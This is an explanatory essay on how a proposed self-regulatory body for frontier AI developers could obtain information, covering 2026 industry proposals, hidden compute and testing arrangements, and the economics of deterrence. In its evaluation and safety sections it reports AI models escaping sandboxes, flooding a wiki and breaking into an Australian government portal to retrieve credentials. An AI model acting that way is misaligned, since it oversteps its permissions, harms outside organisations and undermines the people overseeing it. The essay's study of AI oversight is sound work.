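# Information rights and industry self-regulation of AI developers

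## What are information rights, and why do AI developers' plans to regulate themselves depend on them?

An information right is an entitlement, created by a contract or a law, to receive, inspect or demand information from someone. Regulators rely on such rights, and so do self-regulatory bodies, which are private organisations, usually funded by their members' fees, that write and enforce rules for an industry. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA by approving its rules and reviewing its decisions. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a similar body without a government supervisor. All three are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

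Suppose AI developers set up a body to regulate themselves, and it requires every member to test new models for skill at cyberattacks before using them, even internally. A member in a hurry skips the test. The training records, the empty test log and the messages in which two managers agreed to go ahead are all on the member's own servers. Nothing has gone wrong in public, so outsiders have no reason to ask about the test. If the body asks, the member can claim it ran the test. Whether the body can enforce its rule depends on what it may inspect, whom it may question, and what it can do to a member that refuses.

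Outsiders know of several safety incidents because the companies reported them. Anthropic has described four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These disclosures are welcome, but they don't show how many incidents stayed private.

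### The types of information right

The consequences of refusing a request for information depend mainly on where the right to that information comes from. Under consent-based access, a developer admits a reviewer on terms it can negotiate or withdraw, and if it refuses a request, the reviewer can complain or leave. A duty to cooperate is a membership rule that makes refusal itself an offence, for which the self-regulatory body can fine or expel the member. A compulsory power comes from a law, and a court or a statutory penalty can enforce the demand.

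The duty to cooperate is only as strong as the penalty for refusing. Most brokers cannot do business outside FINRA, so expulsion may shut a firm out of the securities industry, as the Cato Institute (2026) observes. No American law requires developers to belong to an AI standards body to train or sell models, so an expelled developer could continue doing both, with some damage to its reputation.

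Periodic reporting obliges a member to send in set information at set times, such as a yearly audit report or a quarterly count of its compute (the computing power used to train and run models). If a member refuses to report, the missed deadline is obvious, and the body can apply whatever penalty its rules contain. The contents are harder to rely on because the member writes them. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a stricter variant, in which a developer would attest, before releasing a materially new frontier model, that it had followed its own published safety framework. An attestation would not uncover a skipped test, but the body could punish the developer for the false statement if the truth came out later. The developer also would not have to attest for a model it never released.

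Incident notification requires a member to tell the body about an event soon after it happens. The body cannot easily detect a refusal, since a member that hides an incident looks exactly like one that had none. The requirement therefore depends heavily on how an incident is defined. OpenAI wants developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving deployed models, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that OpenAI leaves the phrase undefined. The institute cites the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Where notification is voluntary, a developer can decline to take part. SAFE, a draft scheme still open for comment in early August 2026, would give organisations a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, which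 an industry alliance would analyse. The alliance, launched in July, already had more than 120 members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Inspection lets outsiders examine premises, computer systems or tests in progress. The developer can refuse, but outsiders will know that it has. More often, the developer limits the scope of the inspection. Google would give auditors "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents (such as model cards)", partly to protect trade secrets. A model card is a summary, usually public, of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. An auditor who has the card but no test log would probably never learn that a test did not take place.

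In a document demand, the body chooses which records it wants and the member has to find them. The member may refuse outright, claim legal privilege or commercial secrecy, or hand over some of the records and claim they are complete. A duty to cooperate discourages outright refusal, and a compulsory power lets a judge order the member to produce the records and punish it if it doesn't. The body can also draw an adverse inference, which means treating a refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been damaging. These measures work poorly against a member that hands over only selected records, since only the member knows what else exists.

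Either an employee or their employer can refuse an interview. A company with a duty to cooperate can be required to order its staff to attend or face dismissal, but former employees owe the self-regulatory body nothing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) includes protection from retaliation for employees who report severe risks or breaches of the law. This helps employees who want to talk, but it gives nobody a right to question unwilling ones.

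A subpoena is a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents, and it can be used on people outside the organisation under investigation. If the member that skipped its test had rented some of its computing, the cloud provider would hold usage records, and a contractor might hold emails. Neither belongs to the body, so both can ignore its letters without penalty, and a confidentiality clause may forbid them to answer. If they received a subpoena, they would have to comply or persuade a court to narrow or cancel it. Members cannot create this power by agreement among themselves, because a contract binds only the parties to it.

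The right to publish findings determines whether a body can make public what it has learned. A developer can deny this right in advance through a confidentiality clause, then sue a reviewer who breaks it or end their access. Google's proposal would let companies respond to audit findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report, which would then go confidentially to the self-regulatory body. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to disclose publicly what a government evaluation had found and how they had responded. Under Google's proposal, an auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test, and the company could correct this without customers ever finding out.

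### Setting standards, checking compliance, investigating breaches

Few bodies need all of these rights. An organisation that only sets standards can write a test protocol from published research and its members' advice. One that also checks compliance needs regular access to whatever the rule covers, such as test results or an audit report. An investigation begins with a suspicion that this regular material is false or incomplete, so the investigating body must be able to demand documents and conduct interviews. If the member under investigation has destroyed or altered its own records, the body also needs third-party evidence, meaning records or testimony from people outside the membership.

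FINRA does all of this, so comparing a proposed AI body to FINRA can imply much more than the proposal specifies. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes a range from voluntary codes and standards bodies to organisations that audit members and sanction them through certification and market access. Mark Thomas, a writer on AI governance, uses the stricter end of that range to define a supervised self-regulatory organisation. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), he writes that such an organisation has mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto it, and that its rules bind members with the force of law. Of these features, a voluntary body without a supervisor can have only industry funding.

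### The proposals and pledges of 2026

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023 to advance safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and academics. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to take part in joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The Forum lists information-sharing among its initiatives, but none of its founding aims involves checking what members do. Joining is optional, and as of July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer that was not a member.

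In April 2026 Thomas proposed that the federal government regulate frontier AI through a supervised body like FINRA. Under the plan Thomas described in July, the body's enforcement staff would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Their audits would also cover models used only internally. A statute would require the body to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could act against members directly.

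President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had allowed 90 days. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026), so companies can decline without breaking any rule.

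OpenAI published its blueprint the same day. Large developers would report critical incidents, hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, and face "enforceable consequences" for failures. Once the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology infers that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing allowed, which seems right. The blueprint also usefully calls for periodic assessments by certified outsiders, which would cover "highly capable internal deployments" and thus models that never reach the public.

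Anthropic (2026) took a harder line in its Advanced AI Framework, also in June. Under the framework, developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. They would also submit to independent evaluation and publish regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the agency to be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration and able to block releases from the day it starts work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

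Only Google's June paper adopts the FINRA structure, calling the body a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). A government agency would oversee it. Membership would at first be based on a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used to train a model, until a capability test could replace it. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published framework, within the limits on documents and publication described above. Google says the FARO should "enforce" safety and security measures, but the paper's chapter on frontier models names no penalty for a developer that fails to meet them.

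In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for a standards body modeled on FINRA. Industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were proven, a model would have to pass them before entering the US market, according to the passages in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. Under this plan, the body would receive the model itself. Testers could measure how good the model is at hacking, but they could not tell from it which tests the developer skipped or what the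 developer agreed with a cloud provider.

Within days, news came that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government version, an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. It appealed partly because in June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and had pressed OpenAI to change another before release. The kinds of assessment, the funding and the SEC's role all remained unclear, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas surveyed the field on 30 July and found that enforcement was the least developed part of every proposal. The proposals generally called for models to meet standards before release, but left open who would check and what would happen to a developer that contested or broke a ruling.

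The federal route then closed, at least for now, when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same events, reports that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight. It adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further.

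OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body of the kind Hassabis had proposed. Two days earlier, Aiden Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

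The Authority's planned work, as 李 describes it, is mostly setting standards and arranging for others to check compliance. It would support third-party testing before release, write norms for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself, how it would divide that work with CAISI, or who would have to join. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Stan notes that no enforcement powers have been set out. A norm for reporting incidents is an information right only if somebody can act on a failure to report, and the plan does not yet provide for that.

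On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee is to "receive reports" from the auditors, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditors' findings therefore go to the audited company's own directors, and the Accord gives no outside body a right to see them. It also does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. It creates no new regulatory requirements,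 and Trump called it morally binding.

In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies joined six governments in another voluntary pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to give early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

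The Accord gained target dates on 3 December, when its signatories met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House says the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance (quoted in CNA, 2026). As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Standards Authority, which is supposed to accredit such auditors, appears not to have launched by then. Unless it opens within weeks, the companies will have chosen their auditors before there is a body to accredit them.

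## Which compute, evaluation and safety arrangements could a developer leave undisclosed?

Regardless of who accredits them, auditors will start with what a developer gives them, so they may miss an undisclosed arrangement. This is a deal, practice or result that is relevant to the rules but that the developer has not revealed to the body enforcing them. Some arrangements leave evidence that outsiders can find, such as a large building or an intrusion recorded in someone else's server logs, while others exist only in a contract or on the developer's own machines.

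### Compute

A rule on compute might require members to report every training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the threshold in Google's proposal, and to say where the run took place and who owned the chips. A developer could leave out a run on rented machines or one it shared with a partner. It could also treat work at several sites as separate runs, or classify training as some other use of its chips.

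An outsider who finds a data centre and identifies its owner may still not know whose models it trains, because developers commonly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who uses it. Even competitors rent to each other. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. When two companies pay for one model through a joint venture, each may consider it the other's to report.

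Outsiders can more accurately estimate a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images and then count the cooling units around it, since the electricity that chips consume ends up as heat. They use the size and number of the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, and from that how much power the computers inside can draw. They then infer which chips the owner was probably installing at the time and divide the power by what each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI puts the chance that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value at 80%. Its database covered about 46% of the world's working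 AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

To see what such estimates are worth to a rule-enforcer, take a developer with 100,000 chips, each managing an effective 10^15 FLOP per second. "Effective" allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip it uses as a yardstick, at 1.979 × 10^15, so the example assumes about half of that. Together the chips perform

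100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second

and they reach Google's threshold after

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

The largest site by compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same speed per chip, it would pass the threshold in about 25 hours.

The reverse calculation can rule out some training runs. A run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy the 100,000 chips for more than three years, so a developer with no other hardware could not have finished such a run last spring. Analysts can use power and satellite data to set a similar upper limit for any site whose size they know. Below that limit, they cannot tell whether the chips spent 12 days training a model or answering customers' questions.

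The ceiling also depends on someone having found the site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 237 megawatts of power for the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. Scaling from Omaha and Colossus 2 gives roughly 85 to 120 megawatts for the 100,000 chips in the example. Epoch AI says it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, so it could miss a site able to pass the threshold in under a fortnight.

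A good estimate of a data centre's capacity also doesn't identify its user. Epoch AI lists the user of the Omaha site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)" and describes the rental deals for individual data centres as "often secret". Its totals for whole companies are therefore imprecise. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The 100,000 chips in the example are about 6% of the middle estimate, so an unreported run of that size would fall within the margin of error.

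Outsiders have more trouble estimating the compute used in a training run when it is split across sites. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they stand within about 10 kilometres of each other and share an owner or operator, and it notes that they may or may not be networked together. Linked and unlinked sites look the same from above. If two linked sites each did half of a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, neither would reach the threshold, though the model would. A rule therefore has to count the compute used for each model, and the developer is best placed to add it up, since each landlord may know only its own part.

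Outsiders would find it even harder to tell how a developer divides its compute between training and running models, because the same chips can do both. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development (R&D) and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI derived that split from reported figures, and an outsider cannot check it by looking at buildings. Epoch AI also found that at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training run, which produces the released model, accounted for only a small share of R&D spending on compute. Most of the rest went on experiments. A rule that counts only final runs would leave out most of a developer's R&D, and a developer that calls a large run an experiment might believe it had complied.

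Job records on the developer's machines would settle most of these questions, and a cloud provider's usage records would settle some. It seems right to treat satellite images as one verification method among several, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Evaluation

Rules on evaluation could require a developer to list every test it ran for a given danger, including the model version tested, the result, and who designed, ran and paid for the test. The developer holds nearly all of this information. Outside evaluators hold some, but their contracts may forbid them to share it.

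The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. OpenAI's o3 model then set a record on it. In January 2025, after contributing mathematicians and others raised concerns, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions.

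Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI could have told its contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

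OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder reported that the promise was verbal. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke it, but readers of the o3 score in December 2024 could not have known about the promise. The 50 held-back problems provide a partial check, because a model that had learned the other solutions would probably do much worse on them. Finding out who paid, however, required seeing the contract or hearing from a party to it.

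Disclosure around FrontierMath has since improved. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a note on OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and access to it, and Epoch AI publishes a list of its funders. Both disclosures depend on the evaluator being willing to share the information and its client allowing it.

A developer doesn't need a contract to report selectively. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, a September Axios article, that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs on their models, or more. No one could publish them all in readable form. Anthropic's safety report on its Opus 5.5 model states that the model tried to escape from its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs of an experiment in which it could not finish the task any other way. Anthropic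 deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number, but readers can't tell from the report which other experiments the company ran and left out, and a company that wanted to look safer would leave out more.

A missing report is easy to notice. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google had published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, according to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Critics noticed both gaps immediately because they knew a card should have accompanied each model.

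Developers also test many versions of a model, and the version behind a published result may not be the one customers get. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders can repeat a public test on the released model and compare scores. A large gap would be suspicious, though different settings or added safeguards could also explain it. This check works only for models that outsiders can use. OpenAI has described a model it ran in June 2026 as experimental, internal-only and lacking the full safeguards of its public products, so tests of those products would have revealed little about how it behaved.

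### Safety

Rules triggered by a public release would miss models like the June one, which broke into an Australian government website. A stricter rule might require members to report every model above a certain capability level, including those they don't release, and to record any departure from their published safety frameworks. It might also set a minimum testing period and require notice of incidents within days.

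In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. An outside body that asked only for test scores would have had the same difficulty, and could not have observed the model in use.

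By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed. The companies' own announcements support the claim that the unreleased models are more powerful. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders can infer from such results that a strong model exists, but only when the developer chooses to announce them.

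Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but it is unclear whether those requirements would cover models it never releases.

Exceptions to a published safety framework are easier to find when the model is public. OpenAI's framework calls for protections against a model deceiving its users or hiding its abilities once the model reaches "High" cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, saw no sign of those protections and alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that it needed the protections only when a model with high cyber risk could also work independently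 for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model, but it could not inspect the safeguards. OpenAI may always have intended its reading, but it clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model, which is a poor time to settle what a commitment means. In July, after internal OpenAI models hacked the software platform Hugging Face, outside experts asked whether the company had kept to the same safeguard, according to Fortune (2026). These models were unreleased, and the experts had much less information.

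Shortened testing may leave no outward sign. OpenAI once gave testers months but by April 2025 gave them days, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people who tested o3 had days, and that they described the work as less thorough and short of resources. Their complaints suggest that better tools do not explain the shorter schedule. Without those complaints, the public would have had only the finished safety report, which would look much the same whether testing took six days or six months.

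Incidents vary most in visibility, because some affect other people's systems. In September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Company officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A disclosure norm that did not define "incident" would have allowed this explanation.

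The intrusion in Australia took longer to come to light. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), built from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency had apparently noticed nothing. Its systems held traces of the break-in, but nobody there had a reason to look for them.

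The content of the notice matters as much as its date. In that first email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to the summary in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI probably learned more as it investigated, but a body that had closed the case on receiving the email would have recorded the wrong facts.

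OpenAI introduced a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September, six days after that email, together with six reports of past misbehaviour. The Australian case was not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* suggests this is because OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", for which it aims to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". For simpler cases it aims to publish within six or 12 business days, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Employees can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. One of the six reports concerned a test in October 2025, 11 months earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents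 months afterwards.

The number of unreported episodes depends on how an episode is defined as well as on what developers keep secret. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is not a count of hidden break-ins. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. At present, the developers decide which cases are serious and which are trivial.

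### How visible each arrangement is from outside

The table lists the arrangements from those outsiders can notice most easily to those they can hardly notice. The order in the middle is debatable, and a single employee willing to talk can make any arrangement easy to notice.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What only the developer or its suppliers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late safety report on a released model | The gap itself | Which tests took place |
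| Incident that reaches somebody else's system | Traces on that system, if anyone looks | When the developer knew, and whether there were others |
| Exception to a published safety framework, for a released model | A mismatch between the framework and the safety report | Which safeguards were in place |
| Rented or jointly owned compute at a large site | The site, its rough capacity and usually its owner | Who used it, for how long and on what terms |
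| Test of a different version from the one released | A score that outsiders cannot reproduce | Which version took the test |
| Internal model never released | Results that the developer chooses to publicise | The model's abilities, uses and safeguards |
| Training split across sites or mixed with running models | A ceiling on what each known site could compute | Which work belonged to which model |
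| Undisclosed funding of a test, or access to its answers | Perhaps a weaker score on held-back questions | The contract and the training data |
| Shortened testing | Almost nothing | The test schedule and logs |
| Selective reporting of results | Almost nothing | The complete set of results |
| Incident confined to the developer's own systems | Nothing | Records of the model's activity |

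## How does weak detection limit what a private body can enforce?

A developer that cuts its testing from six months to six days leaves almost nothing for outsiders to notice, so it has little fear of discovery. A self-regulatory body could try to compensate by punishing the breaches it does find more harshly. To work out how harsh the penalty must be, economists compare what a member expects to lose with what it expects to gain. Let p be the chance that the body catches a breach and proves it, F the penalty, and G the gain from breaking the rule. A member that cares only about money complies if

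p × F ≥ G

Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing its model before its rivals. If the body catches half of such breaches, a penalty of $400 million is enough to offset the gain. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty has to be $4 billion.

A voluntary body would struggle to collect $4 billion, because the member can resign instead of paying. Let V be the value of membership, meaning everything a developer would lose by leaving, including any harm to its reputation. No member will accept a penalty greater than V, so F can be at most V, and the condition becomes

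p ≥ G ÷ V

If membership is worth $500 million, the body has to catch at least 40% (200 ÷ 500) of such breaches to deter them. If membership is worth $250 million, the body has to catch at least 80%. If membership is worth less than $200 million, the developer would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught.

These figures are only illustrative, but competition probably makes G large for frontier developers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next round of compute. V is harder to guess. It includes benefits that only members get, such as being able to advertise that they meet the body's standards. But Nash observed that American firms can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits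 without joining, and such benefits don't count towards V. Greater public trust in AI, for example, would help every developer, including one that had just resigned. V also falls if major rivals stay out, since a developer that leaves will look less unusual. Meta may be one such rival, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the planned standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

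A body could loosen the limit by taking a deposit from each member when it joins, or by writing fines into a contract that it can enforce in court after a member resigns. The limit also doesn't apply to penalties from outside the body. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish developers that break public promises such as those in the White House Accord. A developer cannot resign from the agency's jurisdiction, but the agency would still have to find out that the developer had broken its promise.

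Deterrence is harder if the body sometimes punishes compliant members by mistake. If it does so with probability q, following the rules no longer guarantees that a member avoids punishment, and the difference p − q has to be at least G ÷ V. With a q of 10%, the body in the example has to catch 50% of breaches instead of 40%. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a draft that the online forum LessWrong rejected, applies this reasoning to AI developers. It carries little authority, but its algebra is easy to check. In the draft's example, membership is worth 0.48 (in billions of euros, say) and a member gains 0.45 by cheating, after subtracting the cost of hiding it. The proposed fine is 1.46, about three times the value of membership. That could work if the penalty were the loss of a licence the developer needed. But a developer free to resign would do so rather than pay more than membership is worth.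 That caps the fine at 0.48, and the body would then have to punish cheats 94 percentage points more often than honest members.

### Penalties for refusing to cooperate

When the body suspects a breach, it can ask the member for its test logs. If the logs would prove the breach, a guilty member faces a penalty F for handing them over or a penalty R for refusing, and it will choose the smaller. If the member gained $200 million from the breach, F is $500 million and R is $100 million, it will refuse and keep $100 million of the gain, even if the body investigates every breach. R therefore has to be at least as large as F. Adverse inference achieves this by treating the refusal as proof of the breach.

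A high R also puts pressure on innocent members. With R at $500 million, a developer will hand over its logs even if it would rather withhold them to protect trade secrets or customers' data. The investigator needs those logs, but members will tolerate this only if they trust the body to keep the logs confidential. A developer that lost its logs by accident would pay as much as a guilty one, which raises q.

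Even a perfectly matched penalty does little to deter a member that hands over only some of its logs. Suppose the body asks for the right logs in half of all cases and notices a missing file one time in four. Its chance of proving a breach is then 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%, and membership would have to be worth $1.6 billion to deter a breach worth $200 million. The body would notice more gaps if a cloud provider agreed to share its own records.

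### When silence counts as bad news

Economic theory offers some support for holding a refusal against a member. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may reveal it without any legal obligation. A hundred developers might, for example, have safety audit scores spread evenly from 1 to 100, which any of them can publish for free and none can forge. If they all keep quiet, customers assume that each scores about 50, the average. Developers with more than 50 therefore gain by publishing. Customers then realise that the silent ones average about 25, so those with more than 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can correctly assume that a silent developer has that score. Economists call this process unravelling. If it always worked,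 a private body could ask its members for evidence and presume the guilt of any that declined.

It works only if the audience knows that the silent party has something to reveal. Suppose half the developers were never audited and customers cannot tell which. A silent developer might then be an unaudited one of average quality, so customers will value it at about 41. Any audited developer with a score below 41 does better by staying silent and passing for unaudited. Silence about internal incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason.

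Publishing must also do developers little harm. If it hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, perhaps because the audit reveals technical secrets, developers scoring below 20 will stay silent. The evidence must be hard to fake, but according to Brundage (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Customers must care enough about safety to buy from another developer, and businesses in a hurry to get the strongest model may not.

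When an arrangement is undisclosed, as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was, the audience often doesn't know to ask about it. If a body required the same report for every model, including internal ones, a missing report would be more informative, but the body would still need an accurate list of the models.

### Would the body want to catch its members?

A body sets much of p through how many investigators it hires and how often they investigate. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body that chooses how likely it is to investigate members for fraud and how severely to punish them. Members then compete for customers by offering contracts. Because the body serves its members, it investigates less and punishes more lightly than customers would choose. With less threat of punishment, customers have to leave members a larger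 share of the profits to make honesty worthwhile. Members end up with monopoly power even though they compete on contracts.

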